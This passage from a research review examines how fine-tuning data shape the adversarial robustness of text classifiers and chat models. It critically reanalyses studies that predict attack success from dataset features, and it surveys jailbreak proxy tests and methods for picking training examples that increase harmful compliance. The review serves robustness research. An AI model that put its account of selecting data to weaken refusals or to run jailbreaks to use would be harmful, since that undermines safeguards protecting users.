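Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks fail because they learn patterns that really do predict the label but that an attacker can easily reverse. They define a feature as any function h that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if E[y·h(x)] is positive, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if

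E[min over permitted δ of y·h(x + δ)] > 0,

so that the correlation survives the worst permitted change δ. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, including those that don't survive.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that keeps mainly robust features. They trained a network adversarially. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the network's last internal layer produced nearly the same output for both images. They added the result to the new dataset with the first image's label. Features that the adversarially trained network doesn't use come mostly from the random starting image, so they no longer predict the label. As a control, they built a "non-robust" dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each dataset without adversarial training and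 tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training data and method | No attack | Attack, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Attack, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

This experiment isolates the effect of training data better than the comparison by Ding and colleagues, because the test images stayed the same. Replacing the original dataset with the robust one raised accuracy under the weaker attack by 44 points, and results were similar with other architectures. However, the robust dataset is artificial, and its robustness came from a network that had already been trained against attacks. The experiment shows that training data can make a large difference to robustness,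 but it doesn't measure how much naturally collected datasets differ in this respect.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each image very slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, then labelled it as that class. The whole training set looks mislabelled to a person, but networks trained on it classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when each class was always relabelled as the next one. Guessing would give 10%, so the tiny alterations must contain real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability has other sources too, because Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features.

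They also analysed a simple case mathematically. Two classes form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds in d dimensions, with opposite centres and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the data vary in each direction. The classifier knows the distribution exactly, and the attacker pays a penalty, with weight C, for larger changes. The attack then increases the classifier's loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

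where I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Apart from the attacker's penalty, the increase depends only on the data. With two dimensions and C = 2, it is 6 if the variance is 1 in both directions, but about 36 if the variances are 1.4 and 0.6. The total variance is the same, but a small shift in the narrow direction now has a large effect on the classifier.

### Too few examples to learn robustness

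Even when a robust classifier exists, the training data may not contain enough information to find it. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove this with a constructed family of tasks. Each input has d numbers. The first d − 1 are each randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule g assigns a label of +1 or −1 to every combination of them. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny constant.

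An accurate classifier is easy to learn, because the sign of the last number always gives the label. The rule g is also a perfectly robust classifier, because small changes can't turn +1 into −1. But an attacker can set the last number to 0, and a learner must then know g to predict the label. The training data contain no information about g for combinations that didn't occur in them, so on those combinations any learner is right only half the time on average. Prach and Lampert choose d so that n training examples cover at most 1/64 of the combinations. Averaged over all rules, every learning algorithm then has a robust accuracy below 51%. For 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, 23 numbers per input are enough for this result.

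The required number of examples grows exponentially with d, and Prach and Lampert show that an exponential number can also be sufficient. If each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1 and some classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of size ε, then 37·⌈1/ε⌉^d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy against changes half as large. A classifier can reach this accuracy by giving each input the label of the nearest training example. For d = 23 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ examples.

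Real tasks have patterns that an arbitrary rule lacks, so Prach and Lampert looked for a weaker form of the same problem in CIFAR-10. They used networks whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs, so it is possible to prove that no ℓ2 change up to 36/255 alters a given answer. Each doubling of the training data raised the share of test images with a correct and provably stable answer by about 5 percentage points. More computation on the same data helped much less. The networks could also fit the training images robustly, so their main weakness was generalising to new images.

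Like the constructed task, CIFAR-10 has faint features that work like the tiny last number in the proof, and strong features that are harder to generalise from. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each one. The last 2,560 directions together contain 2% of the variance. An ordinary network given only these reached 85% test accuracy, but a robust network did no better than guessing. The first 16 directions contain 72% of the variance. A robust network given only these was correct and provably stable on 64% of training images but only 31% of test images.

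### From pixels to words

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how data affect robustness. The papers link robustness to the number of training examples, the number of dimensions, the distance between classes, how densely examples fill each class, and label errors. But most of them tested only images, based their proofs on simple artificial distributions, and studied one property at a time, so their results may not apply to text.

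One way to apply the mathematics to text is to measure distance between word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. *InfoBERT* (2020), for example, restricts the attacker to edits that move each word's embedding by at most ε. A guarantee against every change of that size also covers every permitted word swap. A proof of impossibility is harder to apply to text, because the point that fools the classifier may not correspond to any word. The distance also depends on the embeddings, so if they come from the model under attack, the limit on robustness depends on both the data and the model.

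Counting changed words avoids this problem. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) considers inputs with n positions, each of which could hold a word. If the positions are statistically independent and the classifier already makes some errors, an attacker can turn almost any input into a misclassified one by changing on the order of √n positions. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) applies to images an inequality that gives a specific bound. If a classifier is wrong on a share p of inputs, the probability that the nearest error is t or more changes away is at most e^(−t²/n)/p. For p = 10%, 27 changes are enough for 90% of texts as long as the average Yelp review in Jin and colleagues' data (152 words), and 64 are enough for 90% of texts as long as their average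 fake-news article (885 words).

These numbers are not predictions for real text, where words depend heavily on one another. The proof also lets the attacker use any replacement word, even one that changes the meaning, as long as the classifier is wrong about the new text. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), which extends this line of work, similarly says that its attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for specific distributions such as images and voice.

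The positive result of Pal, Vidal and Sulam carries over better to text, because it holds for any measure of distance, including a count of permitted synonym swaps. If typical texts from different classes are more than 2ε swaps apart, some classifier withstands ε swaps. Whether this condition holds depends on which swaps are allowed, since replacing "good" with "bad" can change a review's class in one swap.

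*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares two definitions of robustness, which differ when an edit changes the true label. Let h be the classifier and c(x) the true label of input x. Under the first definition, the classifier fails on an altered input z when h(z) ≠ c(x), and under the second, when h(z) ≠ c(z). Even a perfect classifier fails under the first definition whenever an edit reverses the meaning. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out that text attacks exclude such edits only by heuristics, such as replacing words with synonyms. Some measured vulnerability would therefore affect any model.

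Gourdeau and colleagues also show that a training set can lack the information needed for robustness when inputs are discrete. Suppose every review in a collection contains both "dull" and "slow" or neither, and one of these words alone determines the label. Collecting more reviews from the same source doesn't help identify the word, because both rules classify them perfectly. But if an attacker removes one of the words, the two rules give different labels, and any classifier must be wrong under one of them. For at least one of the two rules, the expected robust error is 50% or more, whatever the architecture.

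Robust learning can also require too many examples. Gourdeau and colleagues study inputs of n random bits, with rules that give a positive label only when every bit on some list is 1. Without an attacker, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to n. If an attacker can change substantially more than log n bits, the number needed grows faster than any power of n. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that this number grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can change.

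These sample-size results assume that the labelled examples are the learner's only source of information about the rule. A fine-tuned language model also has what it learned in pretraining, probably from many texts in which "dull" and "slow" occur separately. Training data can still leave a robust rule for text undetermined, but the sample sizes in these results don't carry over to fine-tuning.

Newer theory addresses language models more directly, although *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most methods with guarantees still concern conventional models such as sentence classifiers. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) derives a bound for attacks that edit tokens. The bound depends on how the model splits text into tokens, and choosing among possible splits at random reduces the model's sensitivity. Because the tokenizer is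 part of the pretrained model, this report attributes the limit to the model.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) compares the real distribution of prompts that lead chat models to harmful replies with an artificial one, generated by a second model for adversarial training. If the loss under attack never exceeds M in absolute value, and the two distributions differ by at most ε on average in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event), then the model's average losses under attack on the two distributions differ by at most 2Mε. So if the artificial prompts closely resemble the real ones, robustness to one largely carries over to the other. The bound doesn't determine how robust the model is to either.

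Theory can establish that data limit robustness, either because the classes lie too close together or because the training set doesn't determine the robust rule, but it doesn't give the size of the effect for a particular language model. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, an attack had an 87% success rate against BERT on short film reviews but changed people's labels for only 8%. The attack targeted classifiers rather than human readers, so the lowest possible failure rate could be above 8%. Even so, a limit that applies to every model probably accounts for only a small part of BERT's failures. The rest could come from the fine-tuning data or from BERT itself, and only measurements can separate these two causes.

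## Predicting robustness from the fine-tuning dataset alone

If the fine-tuning dataset strongly affects robustness, the training texts alone should be enough to predict how often attacks will succeed against the fine-tuned classifier. Dang and colleagues tried this for BERT, RoBERTa and three other pretrained models. For BERT and RoBERTa, their best predictions differed from the measured attack success rates by 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points on average. It is less clear that the training data explain this accuracy, because each classifier's test texts came from the same corpus as its training texts.

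### 500 small datasets from nine corpora

In this study, each example is a whole dataset, paired with the attack success rate of a classifier fine-tuned on it. The datasets come from nine public corpora: news stories sorted by topic (AG News), encyclopedia entries (DBpedia), questions (Yahoo Answers), bank customers' queries (Banking77), tweets with emoji labels (from TweetEval), and reviews from Amazon and Yelp. Amazon and Yelp each appear twice, once with star ratings as labels ("full") and once with only positive and negative ("polarity"). Dang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

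1. From each corpus, draw 100 test texts and keep them for the whole study.
2. Pick a corpus at random and draw 900 training texts and 100 validation texts from it, none of them among the test texts.
3. Compute 13 numbers that describe the training texts.
4. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the training texts for five passes.
5. Attack the classifier on the corpus's 100 test texts with four programs and average the four success rates.

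Repeating steps 2 to 5 produced 500 datasets in 72 hours, or about 56 per corpus. Of the four programs, DeepWordBug alters characters, while TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack swap words.

Banking77 and the emoji corpus have far more labels than the others, so Dang and colleagues merged them into 2, 4, 5, 10 or 14 groups, choosing the number at random for each dataset. The merged labels mean little, since neighbouring emoji may have nothing in common. But the merging is the only part of the study that varies a property of the data while keeping the source of the texts the same. A separate analysis of these two corpora would have been close to an experiment on the number of labels, but the paper doesn't include one.

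The fine-tuning settings are also unusual. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, was set to rise over the first 500 steps to ten times the highest value that BERT's developers recommended. The paper doesn't give the batch size, but with 16 texts per step, five passes through 900 texts would take only 285 steps, so training would have ended before the learning rate reached its peak. The paper also doesn't report the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered texts, which would show whether they had learned their tasks properly.

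### The 13 features

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Embedding distribution | mean distance between classes, Fisher's ratio, Calinski–Harabasz index, Davies–Bouldin index, number of clusters |
| Label distribution | skewness, kurtosis, number of classes |
| Learnability | error rate of a small character-based network on the same task |
| Token statistics | average, smallest and largest text length, number of unique tokens |

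For the embedding features, Dang and colleagues turned each text into a list of 512 numbers with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate pretrained network that gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. Each text is then a point in space, and the texts with the same label form a class. Let N be the number of texts, K the number of classes, N_k the number of texts in class k, m_k the centre of that class and m the centre of all the texts. Two sums describe the layout:

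$$S_B = \sum_{k=1}^{K} N_k \lVert m_k - m\rVert^2, \qquad S_W = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{x \in \text{class } k} \lVert x - m_k\rVert^2$$

S_B measures how far the classes lie from one another, and S_W how widely the texts scatter within their classes. Fisher's ratio is

$$FR = \frac{S_B}{S_W},$$

which is high for tight, well-separated classes and close to 0 for classes that overlap. The Calinski–Harabasz index, in the standard form that Lightning AI's *Calinski Harabasz Score* gives, is

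$$CHI = \frac{S_B}{S_W}\cdot\frac{N-K}{K-1}.$$

The index is therefore Fisher's ratio multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of texts and classes. For 900 texts, the factor is 898 with two classes and 68 with fourteen.

The Davies–Bouldin index ignores the labels. A clustering program first groups nearby texts into k clusters, and the index compares each cluster with the one it most resembles:

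$$DBI = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{r_i+r_j}{d_{ij}}$$

Here r_i is the average squared distance of cluster i's texts from its centre, and d_ij is the squared distance between the centres of clusters i and j. Compact clusters that lie far apart give a low value.

Two of the simpler features need careful interpretation. "Unique tokens" are tokens that occur exactly once in the dataset, so their number probably rises with text length as well as vocabulary variety. Skewness is 3 × (mean − median)/s, where s measures the spread of the labels. Treating labels as numbers makes sense for star ratings, but renumbering the topics in AG News could change the skewness even though the texts and their topics stay the same.

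### How close the predictions came

The main predictor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the examples. Dang and colleagues compared it with linear regression and with gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. They scored all three with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (A_i-\hat A_i)^2}{\sum_i (A_i-\bar A)^2},$$

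where A_i is the measured success rate for dataset i, Â_i the predicted rate and Ā the average measured rate. Perfect predictions give 1. Predicting the average every time gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative value.

The "within corpora" test split the 500 datasets at random 200 times, each time fitting the predictor to 80% of them and testing it on the rest. The "held-out" test fitted the predictor to datasets from five corpora, using two more corpora for validation and the last two for testing.

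| Model | Random forest, within | Random forest, held-out | Linear, within | Linear, held-out | Boosting, within | Boosting, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.904 | 0.885 | 0.841 | 0.871 | 0.892 | 0.394 |
| RoBERTa | 0.972 | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.959 | 0.139 |
| ELECTRA | 0.686 | 0.864 | 0.635 | 0.348 | 0.411 | 0.450 |
| GPT-2 | 0.890 | 0.794 | 0.888 | −0.013 | −0.468 | 0.523 |
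| BART | 0.995 | 0.813 | 0.885 | 0.743 | 0.856 | 0.423 |

The random forest's average absolute error within corpora was 3.7 points for BERT and 2.5 for RoBERTa. On held-out corpora, it was 4.5 points for BERT and 4.4 for RoBERTa. The results vary more for the other models. For ELECTRA within corpora, R² was 0.686, with a reported standard deviation of 0.490.

The R² of 0.995 reported for BART must be a mistake, because the paper also reports an explained variance score of 0.960 for BART. That score is the same as R² except that it leaves out constant error, so it can never be lower than R². Judging by the results of the other two predictors, the true R² is probably about 0.95.

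To find out which features the random forest relied on, Dang and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much the predictions worsened. Within corpora, the Calinski–Harabasz index, Fisher's ratio and the number of unique tokens mattered most for BERT, and the same three features plus the mean distance between classes mattered most for RoBERTa. Attacks succeeded less often against models fine-tuned on datasets with many unique tokens, and more often against models fine-tuned on datasets with many classes. The forest predicted poorly for datasets with more than ten classes.

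### Recognising the corpus

All the datasets from one corpus share the same kind of text and the same 100 test texts. A predictor could therefore output the usual success rate for each corpus without learning how training data affect robustness. It could easily identify the corpus from features such as the number of classes and text length. Among the seven corpora that kept their original labels, only AG News has four classes, only Yahoo Answers has ten and only DBpedia has fourteen. Text length probably separates most of the others.

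Within corpora, Dang and colleagues' random forest had a root-mean-square error of 5.5 points and an R² of 0.904 for BERT, which implies that BERT's success rates had a standard deviation of about 18 points over all the datasets. A predictor that used only the average success rate of each of the nine corpora would reach the same R² if the rates for different samples of one corpus typically lay 5.5 points from that corpus's average. For RoBERTa, a spread of 3.1 points would be enough to match the forest's R² of 0.972. Spreads of this size are plausible for random samples from the same source, but the paper doesn't report them.

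The fixed test texts cause another problem. If an attack succeeds on 70% of 90 correctly classified texts, the standard error from the choice of texts is nearly 5 points. If the 100 texts from AG News happened to be unusually easy to attack, all the AG News datasets would have inflated success rates, and the forest would attribute the excess to features of the training data. The 500 datasets can't average this error away because they share only nine sets of test texts, which is another case of the false replication Hurlbert described.

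Dang and colleagues write that they "isolate the effects of the model architecture and inference inputs". Their main results do isolate the model, because each predictor concerns a single pretrained model, but not the inputs, which came from a different corpus whenever the training data did. Other work suggests that the inputs could account for a good part of the predictions. *SALMAN* (2025) uses a language model's embeddings to score individual texts for vulnerability, and reports similar attack success rates when the scores come from a different model than the one under attack. If a text's vulnerability is partly a property of the text, a corpus of vulnerable texts will have a high attack success rate whatever the classifier learned from it.

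The average over four attacks may also hide differences between corpora. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers, reports success rates by attack and dataset. A word-swapping attack that uses a genetic algorithm succeeded on 13% to 80% of attempts, depending on the dataset. BAE, an attack that uses a language model to choose replacements, succeeded on 36% to 71%. On the dataset where the genetic attack succeeded 13% of the time, BAE succeeded 61% of the time. A dataset can therefore seem to produce robust classifiers under one attack and vulnerable ones under another.

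### Held-out corpora from a familiar source

The held-out results are better evidence, because recalling corpus averages doesn't help the predictor with a corpus it has never seen. The random forest's R² of 0.885 for BERT and 0.900 for RoBERTa shows that it learned something that carries over between corpora.

Some of the held-out corpora may have closely resembled corpora used for fitting. Amazon full and Amazon polarity both contain Amazon reviews, and the two Yelp corpora both contain Yelp reviews. If Dang and colleagues assigned corpora to the three groups at random, about half of the splits would put one Amazon or Yelp corpus in the test group and its counterpart in the fitting group. About 71% would have some kind of review in both groups. A stricter test would hold out all four review corpora together.

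Each test group also contains only two corpora. Most of the variation within a group may come from the gap between the two corpora's average success rates, so a predictor that gets both averages roughly right will have a high R² even if it misses the differences between samples of the same corpus, such as AG News. When tested on held-out corpora, gradient boosting's R² for RoBERTa fell from 0.959 to 0.139, which is consistent with at least this predictor having mostly learned to recognise corpora. Linear regression, the least flexible of the three predictors, fell only to 0.829.

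A few baselines would settle much of this without new attacks. One is the list of nine averages. For held-out corpora, a predictor that uses only the average text length would show whether the embedding features add anything. Another check is to subtract each corpus's average from its success rates and features, then predict what is left. Any success would have to come from differences between training samples, since the test texts within a corpus never change. Finally, one could compute the 13 features from the 100 test texts instead of the 900 training texts. If the predictions were just as good, the results would be no reason to credit the training data rather than the inputs.

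### The missing comparison with the model

The results don't include the share of variance explained by the choice of pretrained model, or even the difference in attack success rate between models, so they can't show whether data matter as much as architecture. A high R² for BERT means that its attack success rates differ predictably between datasets. R² would be just as high if the success rates for every other model were 40 points lower.

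One of Dang and colleagues' experiments allows a rough estimate, though they don't make one. They fitted a random forest to the success rates of three models and tested it on a fourth.

| Model left out | R² | Explained variance score | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.806 | 0.812 | 7.0 points |
| DistilBERT | 0.621 | 0.790 | 10.0 points |
| RoBERTa | 0.782 | 0.918 | 6.1 points |
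| DistilRoBERTa | 0.740 | 0.760 | 7.2 points |

Because the features describe only the dataset, the forest can't adjust for a model that is easier or harder to attack in general. Such a difference appears as a constant error, which lowers R² but not the explained variance score. With EVS for that score and RMSE for the root-mean-square error, the size of the constant error b follows from

$$b^2 = (EVS - R^2)\cdot\frac{RMSE^2}{1-R^2}.$$

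This gives about 1 point for BERT, 7 for DistilBERT, 5 for RoBERTa and 2 for DistilRoBERTa. The same figures imply a standard deviation of 13 to 16 points in each model's success rate across datasets. So among these four models, the success rate varied much more with the dataset than with the model.

This is some evidence that data matters, but the corpus effect includes the effect of the test inputs. Also, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa are smaller networks trained to imitate BERT and RoBERTa, so the forest was always trained on results from a close relative of the model left out. And if the same datasets were used for fitting and testing, the experiment shows only that a dataset's success rate is similar across these models.

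The balance between the effects of data and architecture could easily change with models that differ more. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared models before and after fine-tuning, using six attacks and four datasets. Eight BERT-type models became less robust after fine-tuning, by 16.84% on average, while two ELECTRA-type models became more robust. The paper attributes the difference to architecture. However, the ELECTRA result rests on only two models, and ELECTRA's pretraining task also differs from BERT's, so pretraining may explain the difference instead. Dang and colleagues' random forest also did worst for ELECTRA within corpora.

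Research on images has compared the effects of data quantity and model size on robustness, a kind of comparison that is missing here. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that ten times as much training data lowers the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average, and that a model ten times as large lowers it by about 13.4%. These figures cover only amounts, and the paper concludes that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale.

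### Does dense data help or hurt?

Dang and colleagues conclude that the layout of the training texts in embedding space affects robustness, but their statements about the direction of the effect conflict. Under a plot of two datasets, they write that the one with more separated clusters led to a more vulnerable model. In their discussion section, they write that sparse embeddings make models more robust and dense ones make them less robust. But on their conference poster, they write that models trained on data "whose embedding is denser are more robust". In their talk slides, they report clear correlations but give no direction for density.

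The formula in the appendix adds to the confusion. It defines the Calinski–Harabasz index as

$$CHI = \frac{S_W}{S_B}\cdot\frac{N-K}{K-1},$$

with the fraction upside down. An older edition of scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.calinski_harabasz_score*, the manual page for this index in a popular software library, had the same inversion in words. The newer scikit-learn's *calinski_harabasz_score* has the correct order. The slip may have come from there, but nothing in the paper confirms it. The appendix also describes a higher score as better, which is true only of the standard formula, so the calculations may have been right and only the printed formula wrong.

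The choice of formula affects the main finding, which is that robust models go with a low Fisher's ratio and a high Calinski–Harabasz index. Three invented datasets of 900 texts show why:

| Dataset | Fisher's ratio | Standard CHI | CHI as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, more overlap | 0.1 | 90 | 8,980 |
| 2 classes, less overlap | 0.2 | 180 | 4,490 |
| 14 classes, less overlap | 0.2 | 14 | 341 |

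With the printed formula, a low ratio and a high index both indicate overlapping classes, so the finding would be that overlap is associated with robustness. With the standard formula, the two measures can move in opposite directions only when the number of classes differs, as it does between the first and last rows. In that case, the finding may have little to do with density and may only repeat the observation that classifiers with few classes are harder to attack.

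Dang and colleagues' explanation for that observation doesn't help either. They suggest that more classes crowd the embedding space, so classes overlap and robustness falls. But according to their plot, the vulnerable model came from the dataset with well-separated clusters.

The theory of data concentration favours compact, well-separated classes, which suggests the opposite of what the plot shows. The term is easy to misread, though, because Xiong and colleagues use "high concentration" in their survey to mean that a classifier's errors spread quickly as an attacker moves the inputs, which makes it less robust. In earlier work by Si and colleagues, extra training texts made the embeddings denser and the classifiers more robust. Dang and colleagues say that their own result "complements" this work, although they report the reverse. The sign of the density effect will remain unknown until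 someone recomputes the index and plots it against the success rate separately for each number of classes.

### Confounds and causes

Dang and colleagues assume that robustness has two main causes, training data and architecture, and argue that earlier studies confounded the two by analysing models only after fine-tuning. They therefore hold the architecture fixed and use only the data as input to the predictor. They also consider data poisoning a possible confound, because it would alter both a corpus's features and the robustness of models trained on it, but set this aside because they took every corpus from its official source.

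They accept that they may have overlooked other confounds, and they hope that later work will study these from a causal perspective. This is reasonable for a first study of its kind, but they could have identified the test inputs as a confound, since the sampling procedure ties those inputs to the training corpus.

Whether the dataset features cause robustness matters more once a developer acts on the predictions. Dang and colleagues suggest using the predictor to select or prune training data, or to trace a model's weaknesses to particular texts. This assumes that changing a feature would change the robustness. For example, a developer could raise the number of unique tokens by adding texts full of rare product codes. The predicted attack success rate would probably fall, but nothing in the study indicates that the actual rate would.

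Their test with adversarial training is the closest they come to deliberately changing the data. They added attacked texts to the training sets of BERT and RoBERTa, and the forest, which had not been trained on such texts, predicted lower attack success rates for both models. This is the right direction, since adversarial training usually makes models more robust. But misspellings and unusual synonyms also add tokens that occur only once, which the forest associates with robust models, and its predictions might have fallen for that reason alone. A good control would be to add the same number of random misspellings, then fine-tune and attack the model to see whether the measured success rate also falls.

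### What the shortcut saves

Using the predictor is faster than fine-tuning a model and attacking it. In one case that Dang and colleagues describe, fine-tuning took 131 seconds and the four attacks on 100 texts took 4,677, for a total of 4,808. Computing the features and making the prediction took 153 seconds, which is about 31 times faster. Across their tests, the predictor was 30 to 193 times faster. These figures exclude the 72 hours it took to build the 500 examples. At a saving of 78 minutes per dataset, a developer would need to assess about 56 datasets to make up for that time.

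Nearly all of the time saved comes from skipping the attacks. Computing the features took slightly longer than fine-tuning the model, so a developer saves no time by avoiding fine-tuning. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that signals from the fine-tuned model might improve the predictions with little extra computation. They left them out because such signals would mix the influence of the model with that of the data, which is a good reason in a study of causes but not for a developer who only wants to know whether a classifier is safe to use.

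In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) instead checked whether quick tests on finished chat models could predict the results of slower attacks. They attacked 33 openly available models with six automated jailbreak methods, which together produced 727 altered versions of each of 300 harmful requests. A model counted as broken on a request if any version worked. The attacks took about 29 minutes of computing per request for each model, while the simplest quick test, sending the request unaltered, took about a second.

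Plain requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the full set of attacks broke almost every time. Even so, ranking the models by this success rate gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the full attack's success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across six model families (1 would mean an identical order). Two other, more elaborate tests had correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. The plain test needs at least 50 requests, because with fewer a fairly robust model will often show no failures. It is also better at ranking models than at predicting the actual attack success rate.

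Beyer and colleagues gave all the models they tested the same requests, so differences in inputs can't explain the correlation. However, the plain test's results depend on both pretraining and fine-tuning data. The test is more useful than a data-only predictor for choosing between two models, but it doesn't help explain why one is more robust.

### From whole datasets to single examples

Nobody appears to have repeated the study by Dang and colleagues on other corpora. The nearest extension is *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), which studies chat models. It relates features of specialised fine-tuning datasets, such as their sentiment, readability and how similar their texts are in meaning, to the success of jailbreaks after fine-tuning, where the test inputs need not match the training data. The paper also uses causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect passes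 through another. This goes a step beyond correlation, but the estimate depends on the assumption that no unmeasured property of the datasets affects both the features and the success of jailbreaks.

Other researchers score individual training examples instead of whole datasets. *DataShield* (2026) finds the direction in a chat model's internal activity that separates complying with a request from refusing it, then ranks training examples by how far they shift the model along that direction. To check the ranking, *DataShield* fine-tunes models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples and, separately, on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. The examples come from Alpaca and Dolly, two public instruction datasets with no harmful purpose. In the Llama and Qwen models tested, training on the high-scoring examples led to more compliance with harmful requests than training on examples chosen by any rival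 method.

This prediction was followed by an experiment, which the work on classifiers lacks. But it wasn't made from the data alone, because the scores depend on the model's internal activity. It also concerns compliance with harmful requests, which is a broader measure than resistance to jailbreaks. The choice of examples can make a large difference. In earlier work described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), He and colleagues picked 100 harmless-looking examples that would push a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as harmful examples do. Fine-tuning on these raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

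## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data and keep the model

In the study by Dang and colleagues, the test texts changed along with the training texts. Other researchers have changed the training data and kept the model and test inputs fixed. Most of these experiments on text classifiers are a few years old, and the newer experiments use chat models.

### Planting a pattern in the training data

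Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, asked why classifiers cope with some kinds of altered text better than others. They suspected that an alteration does the most damage when a classifier could easily learn to detect it. To measure how easily a classifier learns to detect misspellings, for example, they planted misspellings in its training data:

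1. Give every text a new label, 0 or 1, by coin toss, whatever its real label.
2. Misspell words in the texts labelled 1, each text with probability p, and leave the texts labelled 0 alone.
3. Train the classifier on these texts and labels.
4. Take test texts with the random label 1, and subtract the classifier's accuracy on the correctly spelled versions from its accuracy on the misspelled ones.

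The result is causal because a coin toss assigned the reviews to the two groups, so the groups differ systematically only in their spelling. If Zhang and colleagues had misspelled only the negative reviews, the misspelled texts would also have contained more words like "dull", and the classifier could have relied on those words.

They ran this test with eight alterations, four networks, three datasets and values of p from 0.001 to 1, then averaged the scores over p on a logarithmic scale. Data and model interacted, in that the same planted pattern affected different models differently. On film reviews, shuffled word order scored 1.74 for XLNet, a pretrained model, and 0.59 for a recurrent network. With doubled punctuation marks, the recurrent network had the higher score, at 2.05 compared with 1.09 for XLNet.

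Zhang and colleagues then trained the same networks on ordinary data and tested them on altered texts. The networks lost more accuracy on the alterations they had learned more easily, with rank correlations between −0.64 and −0.82 on the three datasets. The researchers point out that this link, unlike the planted effect, is only a correlation. The alterations were random noise, not changes an attacker had chosen to fool the classifier. So the experiment shows that training data can make a model sensitive to a pattern, but not that ordinary classifiers become vulnerable in this way.

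### Training texts that help or harm robustness

Zheng, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness*, looked for the training texts that make a classifier robust. They fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way and, after each pass through the data, measured how badly a small shift in a text's word embeddings could mislead it. The score for text i is the average over T passes:

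$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \max_{\lVert x - x_i\rVert \le \epsilon} \ell(x, y_i, \theta_t)$$

Here x_i stands for the text's embeddings, y_i for its label, θ_t for BERT's parameters after pass t, and ℓ for the loss, which is high when BERT is wrong. Low-scoring texts tended to be straightforward, and high-scoring ones were often ambiguous even to people. For a third group of texts, the loss varied widely from pass to pass.

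Zheng and colleagues then trained new copies of BERT on half the texts at a time and attacked them with TextFooler. They used film reviews and a set of question pairs in which the classifier must recognise paraphrases.

| Training texts | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: accuracy under attack | Questions: accuracy | Questions: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.1% | 6.1% | 90.1% | 20.8% |
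| Half with the lowest scores | 91.1% | 23.9% | 75.5% | 28.7% |
| Half with the most variable loss | 91.6% | 17.2% | 88.9% | 20.6% |
| Half with the highest scores | 93.1% | 4.7% | 86.2% | 18.3% |
| All, with adversarial training | 91.7% | 29.4% | 90.2% | 27.4% |

Fine-tuning on the low-scoring half of the film reviews instead of the high-scoring half raised accuracy under attack by 19 points, with the same model, attack and number of training texts. The attack success rate, calculated from these accuracies, fell from 95% to 74%. On the paired questions, the gain was 10 points, but the low-scoring half produced a much less accurate classifier. The comparison with the full dataset is harder to interpret because the table has no results for a randomly chosen half, which would show the effect of size alone.

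Training on the full dataset gave much less robustness, even though it includes all the helpful texts. Zheng and colleagues think that BERT learns the easy texts too quickly, so its loss on them approaches zero before it has learned their robust features. When they kept the training loss from falling below 0.2, the low-scoring half produced an even more robust classifier. But their scores come from BERT's own training, and another model might rank the texts differently.

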